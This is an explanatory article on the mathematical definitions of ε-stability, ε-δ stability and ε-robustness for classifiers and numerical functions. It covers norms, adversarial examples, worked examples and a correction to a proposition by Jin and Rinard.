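# ε-stability and ε-δ stability of functions and classifiers, and their relation to ε-robustness

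## Classifiers, small perturbations and adversarial examples

A classifier is ε-stable at an input if it gives the same class to every input within distance ε. A related property, ε-δ stability, applies to functions with numerical outputs and limits how much the output can change within that distance. Jin and Rinard (2020) defined both properties in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*. Neither definition depends on the correct output, unlike the more familiar ε-robustness, which requires the classifier to give the correct class to every input within distance ε.

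Interest in such properties grew out of the discovery that a change too small for a person to notice can make a good image classifier give a wrong answer. We need to specify the classifier's inputs before we can define "small" exactly.

### From an image to a class

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. The input is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Images are usually encoded as in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), where each pixel of a grey-scale picture supplies one number between 0 and 1, its brightness, and each pixel of a colour picture supplies three, for red, green and blue. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels, so it is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, or a point in 3,072-dimensional space.

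Most classifiers apply a score function F to the input x, which gives one number per class, F_1(x), F_2(x) and so on, and then pick the class with the largest number. Suppose that a picture gets 4.1 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and −0.5 for "ship". The predicted class is "cat", and its margin, the largest score minus the second largest, is 0.9. If a slight change to the picture lowers the cat score to 3.6 and raises the dog score to 3.7, the prediction becomes "dog", although each of these scores has moved by only 0.5. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that at every boundary between classes, the scores vary continuously while the predicted class changes abruptly.

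Many networks end with a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one and can be read as probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it never changes the predicted class, but it does change the size of the margin. Any statement about margins therefore needs to make clear whether they are computed from the scores before or after softmax.

### Norms, neighbourhoods and 8/255

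To measure a change to an input, subtract the old vector from the new one and take the size, or norm, of the difference v = (v₁, …, v_d). Two norms dominate the literature:

- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: ‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + … + v_d²).
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number: ‖v‖∞ = max(|v₁|, …, |v_d|).

If a change adds 0.03 to one number and subtracts 0.04 from another, its ℓ2 norm is 0.05 and its ℓ∞ norm is 0.04. For a given norm, the ε-neighbourhood of x, written N_ε(x), is the set of all inputs, including x itself, at distance at most ε from x. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines it the same way, using d for the distance.

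By far the most common choice for CIFAR-10 is the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255. The denominator is 255 because an ordinary image file uses 8 bits for each number, which allows 256 brightness levels from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 scales them to the range from 0 to 1. One level is then 1/255, so ε = 8/255, about 0.031, lets all 3,072 numbers change at once, each independently rising or falling by up to eight levels. Jin and Rinard say this is about 13% of the standard deviation of each colour channel across the dataset.

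The change to any one pixel is small, but the neighbourhood contains too many images to check one by one. Even if each number may take only whole levels, it has 17 possible values (eight up, eight down, or no change). An image with no pixels near pure black or pure white therefore has 17 to the power 3,072 neighbours, a number with 3,780 digits.

The choice of norm also changes which inputs count as near. For the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10, the standard value is ε = 0.5. This allows an attacker to move a single number by half of its full range, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. If the change is spread evenly over the image, though, each number can move by only about 2.3 levels. Moving all 3,072 numbers by eight levels, which the ℓ∞ limit allows, gives a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, well over 0.5. Neither neighbourhood contains the other, so a result for one norm at one value of ε does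 not automatically carry over to another norm.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that it makes no sense for a classifier to respond to differences smaller than 1/255, because an 8-bit image discards them. This argument covers only changes of less than one level. A change of eight levels does survive in the file, so the case for ignoring it has to rest on what the picture shows. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) make that case in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of image classifiers. They take their limits from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label, such as "frog", should stay the same throughout the neighbourhood.

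*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that attacks at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detection algorithms spot the altered images almost perfectly. This is a fair objection to using 8/255 to model a stealthy attacker, but a weaker objection to using it to test the classifier, since the frog may still be plainly visible in an image that a detector can spot.

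A deeper limitation is that no norm measures similarity as people perceive it, which Carlini and Wagner concede of all the distances they use. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but it changes pixel values along sharp edges by far more than 8/255. A neighbourhood in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm therefore excludes many harmless changes, but it is attractive because it is simple enough to prove results about.

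### Adversarial examples

Two groups found the weakness independently in 2013, the first through work on computer security. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) describes an attack on classifiers that separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting keywords in the file's structure. Deleting keywords tends to break a file, but adding them is easy, so the attack only added keywords, up to a fixed maximum. It chose them by gradient descent, repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that lowered the "malicious" score fastest and pulling the result back if it went beyond the permitted distance. Against a linear support vector machine, which compares a weighted sum of the counts with a threshold, 5 to 10 extra keywords were almost always enough, and the file still carried its malicious code. Neural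 networks seemed to hold up much better at first. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' scores, which gave the descent no direction to follow, and the attack did much better once they also steered it towards regions where harmless files are common.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They chose a wrong label and searched for the change with the smallest ℓ2 norm that would make the network assign it, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original; in one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich".

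Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes to handwritten digits with random noise. Adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1 per pixel made the digits hardly readable to a person, but still left 51% of them correctly classified. The adversarial changes also carried over from one model to another. Digits altered to defeat a simple linear classifier caused 35.9% errors in a network with two hidden layers, while random noise of the same average size caused none.

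So the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Goodfellow and colleagues show this with a linear score, which is the sum of n input values, each multiplied by a weight. If every value with a positive weight rises by ε and every value with a negative weight falls by ε, all n changes push the score the same way, and it moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With n = 3,072, ε = 8/255 and every weight of size 0.1, the score moves by about 9.6. If coin tosses decide the directions instead, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.17, which is smaller by a factor of √3,072, or roughly 55. This gap widens as the number of input values grows.

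On a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s, this recipe with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are also vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. The argument is a proof for linear models but a hypothesis for deep networks. Their main evidence is that the same quick recipe works on deep networks when the network's gradient replaces the weights. One network misclassified 89.4% of the digits they altered this way.

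More than a decade of further work has not removed the problem. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with two pictures of a panda that look identical to the human eye but that a network classifies differently. Newer designs such as vision-language models, which connect images with text and can sort pictures into classes they never trained on, are also highly vulnerable, according to recent studies reviewed in *T-VSS* (2026).

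### Robustness and the true label

People describe adversarial examples in two similar-sounding ways. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes them as inputs similar to the original that change the model's prediction to one the attacker chooses. Checking this requires only the model's predictions. Croce and colleagues instead call a perturbation successful if the resulting prediction differs from the correct label. When the classifier gets the original input right, any change that succeeds in the first sense also succeeds in the second. When it gets the original wrong, a change can succeed in one sense but not the other.

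Jin and Rinard define robustness with the correct label. Write y for the true label of x, and f for the classifier. Then f is ε-robust at x if

f(x′) = y for every x′ in N_ε(x).

An adversarial example is any point of N_ε(x) that breaks this condition. Because the neighbourhood includes x, a classifier that is wrong at x fails the condition. Jin and Rinard note that x is then its own adversarial example.

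The definition requires the label y across the whole neighbourhood, so it makes sense only if y is the right label everywhere in it. This stops being true when ε is large enough. In another experiment, Biggio and colleagues altered a handwritten "3" so that a classifier would label it a "7". The version of the attack that favoured typical 7s ended with an image resembling a mixture of the two digits. Such an image is no longer obviously a "3", so the definition may require the classifier to mislabel it.

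This worry is small at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and researchers routinely measure robust accuracy, the share of test images at which a classifier is ε-robust. They run a strong set of attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where these failed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 CIFAR-10 models trained to withstand such attacks. The most robust of them classifies 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly, and 75.28% under attack. The best model without such training reaches 99.5% on unaltered images.

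Those figures include two kinds of failure. For about 18 images in every hundred, the robust model is right on the original image, but the attack finds a small change that makes it wrong. For about six more, the model is already wrong on the original. Robust accuracy counts both groups as failures and does not distinguish between stable and unstable predictions in the second group. Some of those six may flip under a tiny perturbation, while others may keep the same wrong class for every image in the neighbourhood.

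A classifier can therefore resist every small change and still be wrong. As an extreme example, a program that labels every picture "frog" is useless, even though no perturbation of any size can change its output. Brau and colleagues make the same point about certificates, which are computed guarantees that a prediction cannot change within some radius. If a model is confidently wrong at an input, its certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong nearby.

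Jin and Rinard needed a property that isolates this resistance because they wanted to train networks to be steady around natural inputs, even where the output is incorrect, and to pursue accuracy separately. Such a property depends only on the function and on where natural inputs lie, so they argued that a training penalty could capture it without using labels.

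## The two definitions of stability

Jin and Rinard state both definitions at a single input x, for a norm chosen in advance:

- A function f is ε-δ stable at x if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ for every x′ in N_ε(x).
- A classifier f is ε-stable at x if f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ in N_ε(x).

The wording above corrects a misprint in the published definition for functions, which has f′(x) instead of f(x′). Read literally, that definition would compare f with a function f′ that the paper never defines, and the neighbouring point x′ would have no effect. The definition for classifiers has the prime in the right place, so the intended meaning is clear.

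### Reading the definitions

The norm, the input x and the numbers ε and δ are fixed first. The condition must then hold at every point x′ in the neighbourhood N_ε(x), so a single exception violates it. Suppose a function's value differs from its value at x by less than 0.01 almost everywhere in N_ε(x), but by 0.6 at one point. The function is not ε-δ stable at x for δ = 0.5, even though a random search would probably never find that point.

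Both definitions compare the output at each point in the neighbourhood only with the output at x. Under ε-δ stability, two other points may have outputs on opposite sides of f(x), so their outputs can differ by as much as 2δ. If a classifier is ε-stable at x, all points in the neighbourhood have the same class as x and therefore as one another.

The reference is the model's own output f(x), whether or not it is correct. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) gives a practical reason for this. Some training methods add a penalty to the usual loss when a network breaks a robustness condition, and use weights to balance the two. If the condition compares outputs with the true label, the penalty also applies to a network that is steady but wrong. The penalty then partly measures accuracy, which the usual loss already measures, so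 the weights no longer balance accuracy against robustness as intended.

When f outputs one number, |f(x) − f(x′)| is an ordinary absolute value. A score function outputs a vector, so its change has to be measured with a norm. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores class by class and requires each to change by less than the tolerance, which amounts to using the ℓ∞ norm. The choice of norm affects the size of the change. For the picture whose cat score fell from 4.1 to 3.6 while its dog score rose from 3.2 to 3.7, if the ship score stayed the same, the output moved by 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm and by about 0.71 in the ℓ2 norm. A value of δ is therefore hard to interpret unless the output norm is also given.

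### A worked example

Let g(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂, and let a classifier label x "positive" when g(x) > 0 and "negative" otherwise. At x = (2, 1), g(x) = 6 − 4 = 2, so the class is positive.

Adding v = (v₁, v₂) to x changes g by 3v₁ − 4v₂. The largest possible change depends on the norm:

- In the ℓ2 norm, g changes fastest when v points along (3, −4) or directly against it. The vector (3, −4) has length 5, so moving a distance ε changes g by at most 5ε.
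- In the ℓ∞ norm, both inputs can move by the full ε at once, so g changes by at most 3ε + 4ε = 7ε.

For ε = 0.1, the smallest δ for which g is ε-δ stable at x is therefore 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.7 in ℓ∞. With δ = 0.6, g is ε-δ stable at x in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞.

The class changes once g has fallen by 2. The nearest point where this happens is (1.76, 1.32) in ℓ2, at a distance of 2/5 = 0.4, and (12/7, 9/7) in ℓ∞, at a distance of 2/7, or about 0.286. This distance, from x to the nearest input in another class, is the stable radius of the classifier at x.

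At ε = 0.3, the classifier is ε-stable at x in the ℓ2 norm but not in the ℓ∞ norm. The lowest value of g in the ℓ2 neighbourhood is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so every point there is classified as positive. The ℓ∞ neighbourhood contains (1.7, 1.3), where g = 5.1 − 5.2 = −0.1, so the class changes. That point is outside the ℓ2 neighbourhood because its ℓ2 distance from x is about 0.42.

For the same ε, the ℓ∞ neighbourhood contains the ℓ2 one, so stability in ℓ∞ implies stability in ℓ2. The converse can fail. With d input values, the stable radius in ℓ2 can be up to √d times the stable radius in ℓ∞, which is about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image.

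Whether the classifier is stable at exactly the stable radius depends on how it breaks ties. Here g = 0 counts as negative, so the classifier is ε-stable in ℓ2 for every ε below 0.4 but not at 0.4. If g = 0 counted as positive, the classifier would also be stable at ε = 0.4, because the negative points would begin just beyond that distance.

### Changing ε, δ or the input

A model that is stable at one ε is stable at every smaller ε, because the smaller neighbourhood contains no new points. It also remains stable when δ increases, because a larger δ only loosens the condition.

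For a classifier, this means that the class at x is stable at every ε below the stable radius and unstable at every ε above it. So the radius is easy to find with any program that can decide whether the classifier is stable at a given ε. Katz and colleagues suggest a binary search, which tests the middle of a range and then keeps the half that must contain the radius. In the worked example with ℓ∞, five tests starting from the range 0 to 1 place the radius between 0.281 and 0.313.

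A curve, rather than a single radius, describes the stability of a numerical function. It gives the smallest δ that works for each ε, and it never falls as ε grows. For g the curve is a straight line, 5ε or 7ε, but for a neural network it usually bends. In *Concave Certificates*, Chu (2026) bounds risk using a related one-sided curve, which gives the largest rise in a model's loss within a given distance of a data point.

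The curve generally differs from one input to another. Katz and colleagues tested a network from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft at five arbitrary inputs, all with an input radius of 0.018. The largest possible change in any score was below 0.01 at three of the inputs, between 0.01 and 0.02 at another, and between 0.02 and 0.03 at the last. They point out that no single radius suits every input to a classifier. An input deep inside the region of one class should have a large stable radius, while a tiny one may be acceptable near the border between two classes.

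Stability at x also implies stability with a smaller ε at inputs near x. If a classifier is stable at x with ε = 0.3, then it is stable with ε = 0.1 at every point within 0.2 of x, because the 0.1-neighbourhood of each such point lies inside the 0.3-neighbourhood of x. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) are therefore too pessimistic when they argue in *Beyond Robustness* that a proof for one test input guarantees nothing about other inputs close to it, which the test set might have contained instead.

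The proposed remedy, called resilience, requires the classifier to be ε-stable at x and at every point within some distance η of x. If both distances use the same norm, this is equivalent to (ε + η)-stability at x. The ε-neighbourhoods of these points overlap, so they must all have the same class, and together they fill N_{ε+η}(x). Resilience is a sensible requirement, but in this case choosing a larger ε has the same effect.

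### How stability differs from continuity

The letters ε and δ come from the definition of continuity in calculus, where f is continuous at x if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |f(x) − f(x′)| < ε whenever x′ is within δ of x. Here δ bounds the change in the input and ε bounds the change in the output, the reverse of Jin and Rinard's usage.

The more important difference is that stability fixes one radius and one output tolerance, while continuity requires a suitable radius for every tolerance, however small, and lets the radius shrink with the tolerance. In Jin and Rinard's notation, f is continuous at x exactly when, for every δ > 0, there is some ε > 0 for which f is ε-δ stable at x.

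Continuity does not imply ε-δ stability for a fixed ε and δ, nor does ε-δ stability imply continuity. The function 1000x₁ is continuous everywhere, but moving x₁ by 0.1 changes it by 100, so it is not ε-δ stable with ε = 0.1 and δ = 1. A function that is 0 on one side of x and 0.01 on the other is not continuous at x, but it is ε-δ stable there with δ = 0.01 for every ε. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) calls a function with this kind of stability "ε-δ-continuous", which is best read as shorthand for stability with a single pair of numbers.

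A classifier's output is discrete, so continuity at x means that the class stays the same throughout some neighbourhood of x, however small. *Mathematical conditions for Domain Stability* (2024) uses this weaker idea, calling a point "stable" if the classifier labels it correctly and gives the same label to every point within some positive radius. In the worked example, every point off the line g = 0 has a positive stable radius, even a point a billionth of a unit from the line. Continuity at a point therefore does not establish whether the classifier can withstand changes of 8/255 there.

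### Constant classifiers and distances between labels

A constant function is ε-δ stable everywhere, even with δ = 0, and a constant classifier, such as one that labels every picture "frog", is ε-stable everywhere for every ε. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) therefore do not judge classifiers by stability alone.

The definition for classifiers is a special case of the definition for functions. Let the distance between two labels be 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. For any δ below 1, ε-δ stability then requires the label to stay the same, so it is equivalent to ε-stability. For any δ of 1 or more, every classifier is ε-δ stable.

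The threshold for δ depends on how far apart the labels are. If the worked example codes its classes as +1 and −1, distinct labels are 2 apart, so any δ below 2 gives ε-stability.

With more than two classes, subtracting class numbers works when δ is below 1, but gives meaningless results for larger δ because the numbering is arbitrary. With δ = 2, for example, a switch from class 3 to class 5 would be acceptable but a switch from class 3 to class 8 would not. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, object to numerical tolerances for classifiers on similar grounds, because the predicted values may be close while the predicted classes are different.

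### Why no useful classifier is stable everywhere

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that if a classifier is ε-stable at two points and gives them different classes, the points are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, their midpoint would lie in both neighbourhoods and would need to have both classes. In the worked example with ℓ2 and ε = 0.3, (2, 1) is a stable positive point. The closest stable negative points are about 0.7 away, because the line g = 0 is about 0.4 away and they lie another 0.3 beyond it.

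A classifier cannot be stable at every input unless it is constant or its input space falls into separate pieces. Suppose a classifier gives different classes to a and b, and a sequence of steps no longer than ε leads from a to b. If the classifier were ε-stable at every point along the way, no step could change the class, so a and b would have the same class. The classifier must therefore be unstable at one of these points.

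For example, moving from (2, 1) to (0, 1), where g = −4, in steps of 0.1 lowers g by 0.3 per step. The seventh step goes from (1.4, 1), where g = 0.2, to (1.3, 1), where g = −0.1, and the class changes. The classifier is therefore unstable at (1.4, 1) for ε = 0.1.

The argument needs only a chain of short steps between a and b, which exists in every connected input space. *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* (Turnbull and Čevora, 2023) states a similar result for compact spaces, but compactness is the wrong condition. For example, the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3 together form a compact space, but a classifier that labels all points in one interval A and all points in the other B is stable at every point for ε = 0.5.

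For inputs that can take any real value, Izza and Marques-Silva prove a stronger result: every non-constant classifier has at least one point where it is unstable for every ε > 0. Their example is a single-input classifier trained on five examples. It switches class at about 0.6946, and the nearest training example is at 0.7. Checking only the training examples would show that the classifier is stable at all of them for any ε up to about 0.0054, but it is unstable at 0.6946 for every ε.

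Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that attempts to certify robustness are futile, and that any classifier declared locally robust is guaranteed not to be. Their proof is sound, but this conclusion does not follow from it. A certificate at 0.7 covers only the neighbourhood of 0.7, so an unstable point elsewhere does not make it false. The theorem does rule out a guarantee that covers every possible input, but Jin and Rinard wanted stability only around natural inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva's warning that checking a sample of inputs leaves the rest of the space unexamined is better supported.

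The impossibility result has an exception for inputs whose values change in fixed steps. In the ℓ∞ norm with ε below 1/255, the neighbourhood of an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image, so every classifier is trivially stable everywhere. At ε = 8/255 the result holds again, because at most 32 steps of up to eight levels per pixel can turn any 8-bit image into any other of the same size. If a classifier labels one image "frog" and another "ship", it must be unstable at some image in the chain between them. Most images in such a chain are blends that no camera would produce, so the theorem does not rule out stability on real photographs.

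How much this matters depends on how large the unstable region is. Turnbull and Čevora think that instability is acceptable if a randomly chosen input is unlikely to fall in that region, and argue that for images the region becomes small as resolution increases, but this is not true in general. Suppose a classifier adds up all n numbers in an image and checks whether the total is above n/2. If each number is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the image's ℓ2 distance from the boundary is typically about 0.29, so with ε = 0.5 about 92% of such images are unstable, whatever the resolution. In the ℓ∞ norm, the unstable share grows with resolution, and at ε = 8/255 nearly every random image the size of a CIFAR-10 picture is unstable. Natural images are not random noise, so the size of the unstable region has to be measured for them.

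Leino and colleagues avoid the theorem by letting the classifier abstain. They add an extra output, written ⊥, and require only that two inputs within ε of each other never receive two different ordinary classes. In the worked example with ℓ2 and ε = 0.1, the classifier could abstain whenever x is within 0.05 of the line g = 0, that is, when g is between −0.25 and 0.25. A path from a positive point to a negative one then crosses the ⊥ region, which the rule allows because ⊥ counts as agreeing with every class. A classifier that always abstains would also satisfy the rule, so the method is useful only if natural inputs seldom fall in the region where the classifier abstains.

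This obstacle does not arise for numerical functions. In ℓ2, g is ε-δ stable with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5 at every point of the plane. Each of the 20 steps from (2, 1) to (0, 1) may change g by up to 0.5, so the total change could be as large as 10, although it is actually 6. Partly for this reason, Katz and colleagues prefer the definition that uses scores, which they can apply even to inputs close to the border between two classes. Whether small changes in the scores leave the class unchanged is a separate question that depends on the margin.

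### Other names for the same properties

Katz and colleagues defined both properties three years before Jin and Rinard, under the name "local robustness" and with the two letters swapped, so that δ was the input radius and ε the output tolerance. Much of the literature still calls ε-stability "local robustness" or "robustness", even when the definition doesn't involve the true label y. To tell which property a paper means, readers have to check whether it compares f(x′) with f(x) or with y.

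Wurm calls ε-stability "arbitrary classification robustness" because all points in the neighbourhood must have the same class, but it can be any class. Wurm also considers a version where the class is specified in advance, and points out that the two are not always equally hard to check. With some activation functions, a computer may be unable to determine exactly which score is largest, so it cannot find the class of x first. For networks that can use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, a fast procedure translates each problem into the other.

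International standards also use the word "stability", but less precisely. In a draft standard on formal methods for neural networks, ISO (2022) defines it as the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change, and adds that the change should be noise. The draft pairs stability with "sensitivity", which means responding to changes that carry information. The published standard (ISO, 2023) kept separate clauses for the two. In a later draft on statistical methods, ISO (2025) defines stability as an AI system's ability to produce the same output under specified perturbations. This is close to ε-stability if the specified perturbations are all those of size at most ε. Jin and Rinard's definitions cover every point of the neighbourhood, whether or not the change is noise, including any points where a person would want the answer to change.

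Other properties have similar names or use the same symbols. In learning theory, "algorithmic stability" describes a training procedure whose resulting model changes little when the training data change slightly, for instance when one example is removed. ε-stability instead concerns changes to the input of a trained model.

*gRoMA* (2023), which presents a tool for measuring robustness, uses ε and δ as Jin and Rinard do, but compares every pair of nearby inputs in a region instead of fixing one input x. In *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), δ is the input radius and ε is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. Chu mentions Pal and co-authors' work on "(ε, δ)-robust" classifiers, where δ limits the worst-case risk. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, that risk is a probability of error.

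| Name | Used by | Meaning in the terms used here |
|---|---|---|
| Standard robustness | Casadio and colleagues; Wurm | ε-δ stability (Wurm uses < in place of ≤) |
| (δ, ε)-local robustness | Katz and colleagues | ε-δ stability with the letters swapped |
| Arbitrary classification robustness | Wurm | ε-stability |
| Local robustness | Leino and colleagues; Izza and Marques-Silva | ε-stability |
| Stability | Calzavara and colleagues | ε-stability |
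| Stable point | *Mathematical conditions for Domain Stability* | Different: correct class within some positive radius |
| (ε, δ)-global robustness | *gRoMA* | Different: applies to all nearby pairs in a region |
| Probabilistic robustness | *Robustness of Neural Networks* | Different: δ is the input radius, ε a probability of failure |
| (ε, δ)-robustness | Pal and co-authors, as described by Chu | Different: δ limits the worst-case risk |
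| Algorithmic stability | Learning theory | Different: concerns changes to the training data |

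## When stability and a correct prediction give robustness

Proposition 4.1 in Jin and Rinard's paper makes two claims. The first is that a classifier is ε-robust at x if and only if it is ε-stable at x and classifies x correctly. The second is that a function with a numerical output is ε-δ robust at x if and only if it is ε-δ stable at x and its output at x is correct. The paper gives no proof of either. The first claim is true, but the second is false under the paper's definitions. A weaker version of the second claim does hold.

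### The proof for classifiers

Let y be the true label of x, and suppose first that the classifier f is ε-robust at x, so that f(x′) = y for every x′ in N_ε(x). Since x is itself in N_ε(x), f(x) = y and the prediction is correct. It follows that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in N_ε(x), so f is ε-stable at x.

If f is ε-stable at x and f(x) = y, then f is ε-robust at x, because stability gives f(x′) = f(x) = y for every x′ in N_ε(x).

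The first direction holds only because x belongs to its own neighbourhood. If N_ε(x) left x out, a classifier could label all the surrounding points correctly and x incorrectly, and still count as robust. Researchers treat a mistake at x in different ways. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts a zero change as an adversarial perturbation when the classifier is wrong at x, which agrees with Jin and Rinard. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) define adversarial examples only for inputs the classifier gets right, but their definition of robustness covers the whole neighbourhood, including x. Under these definitions, a misclassified input has no adversarial examples, but the classifier is still not robust there.

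Both directions also use a single label y for the whole neighbourhood, which is an assumption about the data, not about the classifier.

If f is stable at x but wrong there, every point in the neighbourhood is an adversarial example. An unstable classifier that is wrong at x might still be right at some nearby points.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri combined the two properties before the proposition was stated. Their 2017 paper, *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, defines "astuteness" as the share of inputs at which a classifier is correct and has a stable radius of at least r. Calzavara and colleagues define robustness as stability plus a correct prediction, so the proposition is true by definition in their work. Jin and Rinard's plan to pursue stability and accuracy separately depends on the two together giving robustness, and TRADES, an earlier training method,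 relies on a similar split.

### Why the equivalence fails for numerical outputs

For functions, the paper measures the error from the target value y. A point x′ in N_ε(x) is an ε-δ adversarial example if |f(x′) − y| ≥ δ, and f is ε-δ robust at x if the neighbourhood contains no such point. Suppose that y = 10 and δ = 1, so that robustness requires every output in the neighbourhood to lie strictly between 9 and 11. Three simple functions then contradict the proposition:

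- A function that outputs 10.5 everywhere is robust, because its error is always 0.5. Its output at x is not the correct value, though.
- A function that outputs 9.2 at x and 10.8 at a nearby point, and stays between those values elsewhere, is robust because its error never exceeds 0.8. But its output changes by 1.6, so it is not ε-δ stable with δ = 1.
- A function that outputs 10 at x and rises to 11 at a nearby point is correct at x. It is also ε-δ stable, because stability allows a change of exactly δ. But its error at the nearby point is 1, which makes that point an adversarial example.

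The third failure occurs because one definition uses ≤ and the other uses <. If both used the same sign, a stable function with f(x) = y would always be robust. The other two failures are more serious, because a robust function need not be correct at x or stable with the same δ.

If "correct" only means an error below δ, stability and a correct prediction at x do not guarantee an error below δ at nearby points. Suppose δ is 1 and the true value is 10 at both x and a nearby point. If f outputs 10.9 at x and 11.8 at the nearby point, its error at x and the change in its output are both 0.9, but its error at the nearby point is 1.8.

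Two one-way results do hold:

- If f is ε-δ robust at x, then its error at x is below δ and it is ε-2δ stable at x.
- If f is ε-δ stable at x and its error at x is at most η, then it is robust at x for every tolerance above η + δ.

Both follow from the triangle inequality. For the first, robustness applies to x itself, so |f(x) − y| < δ. For any other x′ in the neighbourhood,

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ |f(x′) − y| + |y − f(x)| < δ + δ = 2δ.

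For the second,

|f(x′) − y| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − y| ≤ δ + η.

The same argument covers functions that output a vector, such as the scores for each class, if one norm measures all the differences.

Neither bound can be tightened in general. When y = 10 and δ = 1, outputs of 9.01 and 10.99 are both acceptable, and they differ by 1.98. If the output is 10.3 at x and 10.8 at a nearby point, then η = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, and the error at the nearby point is exactly 0.8.

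Converting robustness into stability and back also loses information. Robustness with δ = 1 implies an error below 1 at x and a change below 2 around it. Those two bounds alone allow an error of almost 3 at a nearby point, because the change could add to the error at x instead of cancelling it.

Classifiers avoid this problem because a label is either right or wrong. The distance between labels is 0 or 1, so an error below 0.4 means that the label is correct, and a change of at most 0.8 means that it has not changed. The first result, with δ = 0.4, therefore gives exact correctness and exact stability. In the second result, η and δ can both be 0, so f(x′) equals y throughout the neighbourhood.

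The first version of the paper, which Jin and Rinard titled *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, did not contain the error. It defined an ε-δ adversarial example as a point where the output differs from f(x), rather than from y, by at least δ. Robustness in that sense is the same as ε-δ stability, except with < instead of ≤. The first version also stated the proposition only for classifiers. The later version replaced f(x) with y in the definition and added the half about functions, where the equivalence fails.

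The mistake matters for models that predict a quantity, because the two tolerances add up. If a temperature forecast is within 0.3 degrees of the target at x and changes by at most 0.5 degrees across the neighbourhood, its error there can reach 0.8 degrees. The mistake does not undermine the paper's experiments, which concern image classification.

### From one input to a test set

The classifier half implies that robust accuracy on a test set is the share of inputs at which the classifier is both correct and stable. Brau and colleagues define it this way, but they use "robust" to mean stable. When ε = 0, every classifier is stable everywhere, so robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

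Robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which a classifier is both correct and stable. The share correct and the share stable put limits on it but do not determine it. Suppose that a classifier is correct on 90% of the test inputs and stable on 60%. Its robust accuracy can range from 50%, if all the wrong predictions are stable, to 60%, if none of them are. If correctness and stability were independent, it would be 54%. In general, if A is the share correct and S the share stable, robust accuracy lies between A + S − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of A and S.

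The same reasoning gives bounds on stability when accuracy and robustness are known. Bunzel's most robust model has an accuracy of 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack. If the attacks found every adversarial example, the model is stable on at least 75.28% of the images. It could also be stable on any of the 6.4% that it gets wrong without an attack, so the stable share could be as high as 81.7%.

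The identity depends on checking the whole neighbourhood, including x. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, instead considers one specified perturbation of each input, such as a particular kind of noise. The perturbation can then turn a wrong prediction into a correct one. Suppose again that 90% of predictions are correct on the original inputs and that the perturbation leaves 60% of all predictions unchanged. If all the unchanged predictions are correct, the 10% that were wrong must have changed, and with only two classes they are now correct. Accuracy after the perturbation is therefore 70%, higher than the 60% of predictions that were unchanged.

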